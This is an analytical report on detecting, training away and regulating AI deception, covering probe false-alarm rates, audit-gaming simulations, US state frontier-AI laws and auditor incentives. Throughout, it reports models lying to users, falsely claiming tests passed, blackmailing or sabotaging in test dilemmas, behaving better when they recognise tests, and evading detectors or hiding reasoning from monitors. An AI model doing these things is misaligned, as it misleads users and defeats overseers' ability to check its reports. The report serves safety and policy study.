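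Keeping false alarms low is therefore a sensible precaution, but the experiments don't establish how low they need to be. They do show that a developer could easily end up with many false alarms. At a true-positive rate of 90%, a probe trained on matching data flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a large Llama model and 1.9% of those from a large Qwen model. Probes trained on other datasets flagged 4% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen.

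### When honest answers receive most of the penalties

Half of the answers in these experiments' training data were deceptive, a far larger share than there would be in ordinary traffic. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector from the first worked example (*t* = 95%, *f* = 1%) has a precision of 8.7%, so if the developer penalises every alarm, 91% of the penalties fall on honest answers. Cundy and Gleave updated their model after every 512 answers or fewer. At this base rate, a batch of 512 would include about five wrongly penalised honest answers, but there would be only about one correctly penalised lie for every two batches.

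What the model learns from these penalties depends on which honest answers raise alarms. If those answers have nothing in common, the penalties are mostly noise. But a lie is 95 times as likely as an honest answer to be penalised, so training still favours honesty, though the model has few lies to learn from.

But suppose that answers admitting a failure make up 2% of honest answers and cause half of the false alarms. About 25% of honest admissions would then receive a penalty, compared with 0.5% of other honest answers. Per million answers, the model would receive about 5,000 penalties for admitting a failure and 950 for deceiving. When something has gone wrong, the model would do better by being honest only if the detector caught more than half of the lies about it, instead of a third. The model could also learn to avoid the subject, which might mislead the user. Expert review prevents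 these problems by penalising only the 950 deceptive answers, but it takes nearly 11,000 reviews per million answers.

One advantage of deception being rare is that the training data would contain few undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave's preference data contained about 117,000 answers, half of them deceptive, so a detector that catches 95% would miss about 2,900 lies. If only 1 answer in 1,000 were deceptive, it would miss about six. A reward model could hardly learn to recognize undetected lies from six examples. Neither study tested this, and a model that tries out its own answers could still discover a lie that earns a high score.

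When deception is rarer, experts also have to label more answers to build the detector. Cundy and Gleave consider a case in which 10% of answers are deceptive and the probe needs 3,000 deceptive examples. Experts would have to label about 30,000 random answers to find them, roughly three quarters of the expert labels the method uses. If only 1 in 1,000 answers were deceptive, they would have to label 3 million.

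Developers therefore usually ask models to produce lies. *Scaling Trends* found that a probe trained on such examples may miss spontaneous lies. In its tests, the same two models told most of their lies on instruction and a minority unprompted. The probe nearly always scored an instructed lie above the honest answer to the same question, but at its working threshold it caught only 9% of the 8-billion-parameter model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the 70-billion-parameter model's. Many of these spontaneous lies were subtle, and some disclosed the awkward fact almost as plainly as the honest answer did, so a few may not be lies. Even so, 9% is far below the minimum catch rate of a third. If the probe caught only 9% in training, the scores would reward spontaneous deception.

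### Many copies of one model

A service runs many copies of a model, all with the same weights. If one copy falsifies a report, the others would probably do the same in the same situation, whereas an employer learns little about the rest of the staff from one employee's false report. The developer can test the model by rerunning that situation a few hundred times and counting how often it deceives.

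This makes a confirmed case more valuable. Suppose a particular situation always leads a model to deceive and comes up in 1 session in 100,000, which is ten times a day on a service with a million daily sessions. Each case does harm worth 101 reviews, as in the earlier examples. If confirming one case lets the developer fix the problem 30 days sooner, it prevents about 300 more cases, and the value of the catch, *B*, rises from 101 to about 30,000 reviews.

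By the cost rule, a session is worth reviewing if it has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being the first known case. A random session has a 1 in 100,000 chance, so evidence that slightly more than triples the odds is enough to justify a review. This calculation applies only to the first known case of each kind of problem, because a tenth example adds little to what the developer can fix. A company should therefore give extra reviews to suspicious sessions that don't resemble any problem it has already confirmed.

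A deception that copies of a model repeat often is also hard to hide. If each case has a 1% chance of being caught, reviewers have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the first 300, which is a month of cases at ten a day.

But copies can also fail together. Suppose a model reports success whenever a testing tool returns nothing, and a faulty software update makes the tool return nothing. The service might have no deception for 99 days and then 10,000 cases on the hundredth. Its average base rate would be 1 in 10,000, the same as if 100 cases occurred every day. Random reviews in the first 99 days would find nothing, however many sessions the team examined, and 500 reviews on the hundredth day would catch only a small fraction of the cases.

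The rule of three can't prevent this mistake, because it applies only to the conditions the sample came from. To find the problem in advance, the developer has to create the unusual condition, for example by giving the model broken tools and checking its reports. The results wouldn't give a base rate, but they would show what could happen if that condition arose in many sessions at once.

### Whether honesty training carries over

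When a developer finds a kind of misbehaviour, the obvious remedy is to train the model on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic. Its main tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. These tests don't measure deception as such, but they address the same question of whether good behaviour carries over to other cases.

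Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the tests and in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on test-like cases didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. They warn that such training can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

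A less similar dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, worked better. It matched the improvement on the tests with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The misbehaviour rate was 19% without a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

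In another experiment, training on both documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training with rewards.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a low score can be misleading. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios like the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. Yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Its misbehaviour rate also rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers partly suppressed its recognition of tests. Either narrow training or test recognition could have lowered its scores without making it behave as well in other situations.

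Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods for ten problems, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the study provides less evidence about kinds of deception that nobody yet measures.

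In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could also adopt different values, depending on which documents came first. A developer therefore can't predict how a model will act in a new situation from the examples of honest behaviour alone.

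In a December 2026 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The successes in *Teaching Claude Why* are compatible with this, because some kinds of training carried over much better than others. Lindsey's assessment is a reason to expect a new training method to have narrow effects until tests on quite different tasks show otherwise.

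### How long a low rate lasts

A low measured rate of deception applies to one version of a model doing a particular mix of work. Suppose a company measures a base rate of 1 in 10,000 sessions and then adds a feature that accounts for 2% of sessions. If honesty training doesn't carry over to that feature and the model deceives in 5% of those sessions, the overall rate rises to about 11 in 10,000, even though the model's weights and its rate on the old work haven't changed. The company should measure again when it adds tools or new kinds of work, as well as when it retrains the model.

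If a company used a detector to train a model, it also needs a different detector to measure the result. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the probe used in training flagged few answers from models that had become honest and few from models that had learned to evade it. The company therefore can't tell from a fall in alarms after training which of the two has happened.

Detection can also get worse while a model's behaviour stays the same. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a detector relies on written reasoning, its true-positive rate may fall. A company that still used the old rate to correct its estimates would then report a drop in deception that never happened.

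## What developers gain or lose by concealment

A company is being deceptive if it knows that its detector has got worse and still presents the fall in alarms as a fall in deception. Publishing figures from an outdated detector by mistake isn't deceptive. Developers can also conceal things less directly, by running a safety test several times and publishing only the best result, leaving out a test that went badly, or reporting an incident months late.

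Developers can also choose what counts as a case. Transluce's judge found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions, but severe overselling in only 1.8%. A company with these results could publish 1.8% as its "rate of overselling" and mislead most readers, although the number is correct for severe cases. Outsiders would struggle to notice because estimates from public chat data are least accurate for deception.

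### Why looking harder can make a company look worse

Suppose two companies each handle a million sessions a day, of which 100 are deceptive. The first investigates only customers' complaints and confirms two deceptive sessions a day. The second reviews its 500 highest-scoring alarms, as in the earlier example, and finds up to 51. If its reviewers also mislabel 7% of the honest sessions they read, they add about 31 false cases. The second company could then report up to about 82 cases a day while the first reports two, although their models deceive equally often.

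False alarms can also make a company decide not to search. Suppose a thorough search costs $200,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a real problem. Finding the problem early saves the company $6 million, but announcing it costs $3 million in lost business. On average the search saves $600,000 and costs $500,000, so it's worthwhile. Now add a 5% chance of a false alarm that the company has to announce before it can rule it out. The average cost rises to $650,000, so a company that considers only its own profits won't search.

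In *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025) model a related choice, in which a firm that investigates harms early has fewer resources left for innovation. They find that early investigation by the firm isn't always efficient, and that in some cases the regulator should do all of it. AI developers would then have to give the regulator access to logs and unreleased models.

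A regulator could also ask every company for the same measurement, such as the number of deceptive cases in a random sample of a fixed size, judged with the same rubric. The regulator would then no longer penalise companies for running extra searches.

### Gaming a series of audits

Many rules require companies to report regularly, which gives them time to learn what an auditor checks. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate a company that reports twice a year for six years on how fairly its system treats people. The auditor decides in advance which of the 12 reports to check. For those, the auditor learns the true value and objects if the reported value *m* differs from it by more than

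1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

where *n* is the size of the company's sample. This is the usual 95% margin of error. When *m* is 0.5, it is 3.1 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 people and 9.8 points for a sample of 100.

The benchmark includes four ways a company can distort a report. It can delay by reporting the value from two rounds earlier. It can drift by adding 5 points to every result, which is too little to look absurd. It can choose among metrics by calculating five estimates and reporting the highest. Or it can use attrition, cutting its sample from 1,000 to 100 when results are poor and then adding 5 points. The table shows what happens when the auditor checks every third report. Harm is the size of the error times the number of people affected.

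| What the company does | Reports that pass before the auditor objects | Harm to people in unchecked reports | Harm to people left out of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 2.0 | 400 | 0 |
| Choice among metrics | 2.7 | 375 | 0 |
| Delay | 6.4 | 163 | 0 |
| Attrition | 12 (never caught) | 39 | 534 |

Drift fails at the first audit because a 5-point error is larger than the 3.1-point margin. Attrition leaves a smaller sample with a wider margin, so the same error falls within it. Attrition also makes the company's record look better, since harm among the people still counted drops by about 90%. Most of the harm now affects people who don't appear in the report.

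Burnat and Davidson show that an auditor with a fixed schedule who relies only on this margin can't prevent both exaggeration and shrunken samples. If the auditor skips even one report, the company can exaggerate in that one. If the auditor checks all 12, the company can shrink its sample. This holds for errors between the two margins, here 3.1 to 9.8 points. An auditor who also rejects samples below 500 would catch the shrinkage at the first audit, but would also reject honest reports from companies that serve few people. The company could still exaggerate in any report the auditor skips.

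Another auditor in the simulation, the escalating auditor, starts checking every report after finding one suspicious error. This cuts the harm from drift from 400 to 200 but never catches attrition. A company that knows the audit schedule and exaggerates only in reports that won't be checked escaped all five auditors in the benchmark. It did more harm under the escalating auditor (500) than under the one that checks every third report (400), because the escalating auditor planned only two audits and found no suspicious error that would trigger more.

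Keeping the schedule secret should help, though Burnat and Davidson didn't simulate it. If the auditor privately picked four of the 12 reports at random, a company that added 5 points to one full-sample report would escape 67% of the time. If it did so in six reports, it would escape only 3% of the time.

The auditor can still announce how much it will check. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) model audits of whether AI companies remove people's data from trained models on request. They prove that announcing the intensity of inspections makes auditing more cost-effective, because the announcement acts as a commitment, as it does in the inspection game.

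Ordinary sampling error causes audits to flag about 5% of honest reports, so an honest company that faces four audits has roughly a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold can reduce that chance to about 5%. But a company that picks the best of five metrics then gets 4.2 reports past the auditor on average instead of 2.7, which gives it about nine more months without being flagged.

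The simulated companies follow fixed strategies instead of searching for the best one. Burnat and Davidson chose realistic settings from published audits of content moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act, but used no company's actual records. The benchmark is therefore evidence of how audit rules can fail, but not of how often companies exploit them. An AI developer could use attrition by estimating its deception rate from 300 sessions instead of 30,000. A regulator could remove that advantage by judging developers on the upper end of the confidence interval, because a small sample would then make the result look worse.

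### Redesigning a violation after detection

A company that gets caught may change the form of its violation instead of stopping. If a regulator objects that a developer left failed tests out of its reports, the developer could include them but change what counts as a failure. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a game in which a firm can pay to redesign a violation after the regulator detects and punishes it, and the regulator then has to detect the new version. The game has three equilibria: firms comply from the start, violate the rules until the regulator recognises the violation, or keep redesigning the violation.

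How much a firm gains or loses depends on how quickly its violation is detected. As a simplified example, suppose the violation earns the firm $100,000 a month, the fine is $300,000 and a redesign costs $200,000.

| Time the regulator needs to detect each version | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| More than 5 months | Redesigns after every fine |
| 3 to 5 months | Violates once, then stops |
| Less than 3 months | Complies from the start |

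If the regulator cuts detection time from 12 months to 6, it handles twice as many cases a year, but the firm keeps violating the rules. Cutting detection time from 6 months to 4 ends the violation after the first fine. Jin and colleagues likewise find that AI monitoring reduces harm only if the regulator invests enough to cross a threshold. More monitoring below that threshold can add to the regulator's workload without making anyone safer.

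The threshold rises if the firm also uses AI to make redesigns cheaper. In the example, if a redesign cost only $50,000, the regulator would have to detect each version within 3.5 months instead of 5. Jin and colleagues find that when there are too few people to check the AI's alarms, false positives matter as much as the intensity of detection.

*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* argues that firms can use algorithms to change how a competition-law violation looks while keeping its profits. It distinguishes detecting conduct from recognising it as a violation, and argues that enforcement depends on how quickly agencies learn new patterns. An AI regulator would also struggle to recognise violations if each company's reports used different tests and definitions. Standard definitions would make altered violations easier to recognise, though companies would then look for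 whatever the standard left out.

### What the state laws require

Three US states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. The first, California's SB 53, protects whistleblowers and requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have similar requirements.

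The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out the amended RAISE Act. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state a summary of how they assessed risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

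Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither California nor New York requires one. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists California's fines, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives the state's reporting deadlines.

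| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
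| Who can seek the fine | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. A model's deception qualifies only if the model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that falsely tells a customer that the tests passed would almost never qualify, so most of the deception that Transluce and OpenAI measured falls outside these laws.

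The exception for tests is useful because a developer can try hard to provoke deception without creating incidents it has to report. But the developer is the first to judge whether a case shows a "materially" higher risk, and it can judge in its own favour. The 72 hours also start only when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred (New York's law also starts them at a formal determination). A company that rarely looks for incidents may never reach that point. Regulators therefore have reason to ask how a company searches for incidents as well as how many it found.

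California's legislators amended their law before passing it so that some kinds of incident count only if they actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This leaves out near misses of those kinds. Definitions are uncertain in Europe too. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the fullest account of what companies must report comes from non-binding guidelines and a voluntary code of practice.

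### What a $1 million fine deters

A company that considers only money will conceal a problem if the gain exceeds the expected penalty. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) gives the chance of detection needed to deter a violation as the gain divided by the penalty. A $1 million fine with a 50% chance of detection costs the company $500,000 on average, so it deters concealment only when the gain is less than $500,000. If the chance of detection is 10%, the gain must be less than $100,000.

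This assumes that the company keeps its gain. If it loses the gain when caught, as in the inspection game, a 50% chance of detection deters concealment worth up to $1 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that these fines cover, takes in more than that in a day. If hiding a bad test result let the company release a model early and keep an extra $20 million, the fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain.

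Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's maximum fines were originally ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California's maximum also started at $10 million. One act of concealment might count as several violations, such as a missing report and a false statement, which would raise the total fine.

Besides fines, a developer caught concealing information may lose customers, business partners may cancel contracts, and people who suffered harm may sue. The New York and Illinois laws don't give private parties a right to sue over violations, but they leave companies' duties under other laws in place.

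These losses deter concealment less than their size suggests, because a company may suffer many of them if it discloses the problem. Let *D* be what disclosure would cost the company, and *X* the extra cost if someone discovers that it hid the problem. Concealment costs more on average than disclosure when

chance of detection > *D* / (*D* + *X*)

This is the minimum audit rate from the inspection game, with *D* as the gain and *X* as the penalty. Suppose disclosing a problem would cost a company $30 million in lost business. If the company hides the problem and someone finds out, it loses the same $30 million, loses another $20 million because customers stop trusting its reports, and pays a $1 million fine. The chance of detection must then be about 59% to deter concealment. It would have to be 60% without the fine and 50% with the original $10 million fine.

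Contracts can have a larger effect. If the company's customers had negotiated $50 million in damages for false safety reports, the required chance of detection would fall from 59% to 30%. It would fall almost as far, to 32%, if customers reacted less harshly to honest disclosure and *D* were $10 million instead of $30 million. Customers give companies a reason to hide problems when they punish admitted problems as severely as hidden ones.

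Employees can raise the chance of detection. If each person who knows about a concealed result independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 14% when five people know and 46% when 20 know. But employees influence one another, so the chance could be much lower in a company where speaking up ends careers. Illinois bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a violation, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel.

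The company's losses may also matter little to the person who decides whether to conceal a problem. A manager who earns a bonus for releasing a model on time, and leaves before anyone finds the problem, pays none of the fine. Georgetown Law (2026) argues that effective deterrence requires holding chief executives, managers and investors personally responsible when they help create unlawful business models. It also proposes requiring companies to document how they turn policy into code, which would help investigators trace a decision to the people who made it.

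### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the audited company for work has a reason to overlook problems. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They studied the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of particulate readings exceeded the legal limit, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

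The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, so the auditors didn't depend on the plants for work. Independent teams repeated a random selection of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. Because the experiment introduced the changes together, it can't show how much each contributed. But it is much stronger evidence than a simulation, because real auditors and plants had money at stake.

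Illinois adopted only part of this system. Its law bars developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. An auditor who reports too many problems could lose next year's contract, and the law doesn't provide for repeating a random sample of the audits.

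Another possible remedy is to pay auditors for each violation they find. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) explains why this could fail. In its model, auditors choose whether to invest in good methods, and AI companies see that choice before deciding how safely to work. Good auditing costs the auditor 1 unit more than poor auditing, which detects nothing. Suppose companies behave safely only when they face a good auditor, and the government pays 1.2 units in one of two ways.

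| | Good auditor's profit | Poor auditor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment to every auditor, withdrawn if it missed an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

A good auditor deters all violations, so it finds none and earns no bounty. Auditors then stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. In the second scheme, which Bova and colleagues call "vigilant incentives", a good auditor is paid even when there is nothing to find. The payment must exceed the extra cost of good auditing, which is 1 unit here.

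A company can plant deceptive transcripts to keep its own reviewers alert, but a government can't easily plant a concealed test result inside an AI developer. The government can instead pay for the audit and check the quality of the auditor's work.

The government can withdraw a payment only if it discovers what the auditor missed. In Gujarat, independent teams did this by repeating measurements soon afterward. Bova and colleagues rely on the government monitoring AI incidents, which might not reveal a false safety report for years, if ever. An AI regulator could follow Gujarat more closely by having a second team rerun some of the tests and compare the published results with the original logs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, a 2026 paper on inspecting AI systems, cites work showing that a separately paid supervisor can make a promise to inspect credible but may also collude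 with those it supervises. Assigning supervisors at random makes collusion harder.

In the model, a payment of 1.2 units isn't enough to make good auditing profitable if companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does. Larger payments produce more good auditors but also slow down companies whose work carries little risk. The benefits are weaker when the model includes 10 AI companies instead of 50, and fewer than 10 may be building the most capable systems.

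### Lighter penalties for self-reporting

Regulators can also make disclosure cheaper. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, argued for charging violators who come forward slightly less than the penalty they could expect if they stayed silent. With a $1 million fine and a 50% chance of detection, silence costs $500,000 on average. If the fine for a self-reported violation is $450,000, a company saves money by reporting. Deterrence hardly changes because the violation still costs the company almost as much. The regulator doesn't have to search for violations that companies report, and it learns about the half it would have missed.

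The objection is that leniency makes violations cheaper. If companies that report pay nothing, the expected fine for a violation falls from $500,000 to zero, and they have less reason to prevent one. A company could plan to break a rule, profit from it and then confess. The $450,000 fine limits this problem because it is close to the $500,000 expected fine. A regulator could also take away any profit from the violation and refuse the discount to companies that report only after an investigation has begun.

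To set the discount for self-reporting, the regulator has to estimate the chance of detection, which is hard when most concealment stays hidden. If the true chance is 10%, companies that stay silent pay only $100,000 on average, and no company will volunteer to pay $450,000. Lowering the fine for self-reporting to $90,000 would bring companies forward, but violations would cost them no more than they do now. To make violations cost more without discouraging reports, the regulator has to detect more of the companies that stay silent.

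The state laws fine a company for failing to report an incident, but an incident alone isn't a violation, so a company can report some incidents without being fined. But a report could also reveal that the company broke its own safety framework, which is a violation, and none of the three penalty sections provides for a lower fine if the company reports itself.

A company that would lose $30 million in business if customers learned of an incident cares much more about who sees its report than about a discount on a $1 million fine. New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymous totals. Companies therefore risk losing less business when they report honestly or raise a false alarm, which they can correct in an amended report. However, customers cannot tell which developer had the incident. A regulator could keep early reports confidential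 while it checks them and then publish the confirmed cases that customers need to know about, but companies would report less readily if they expected publication.
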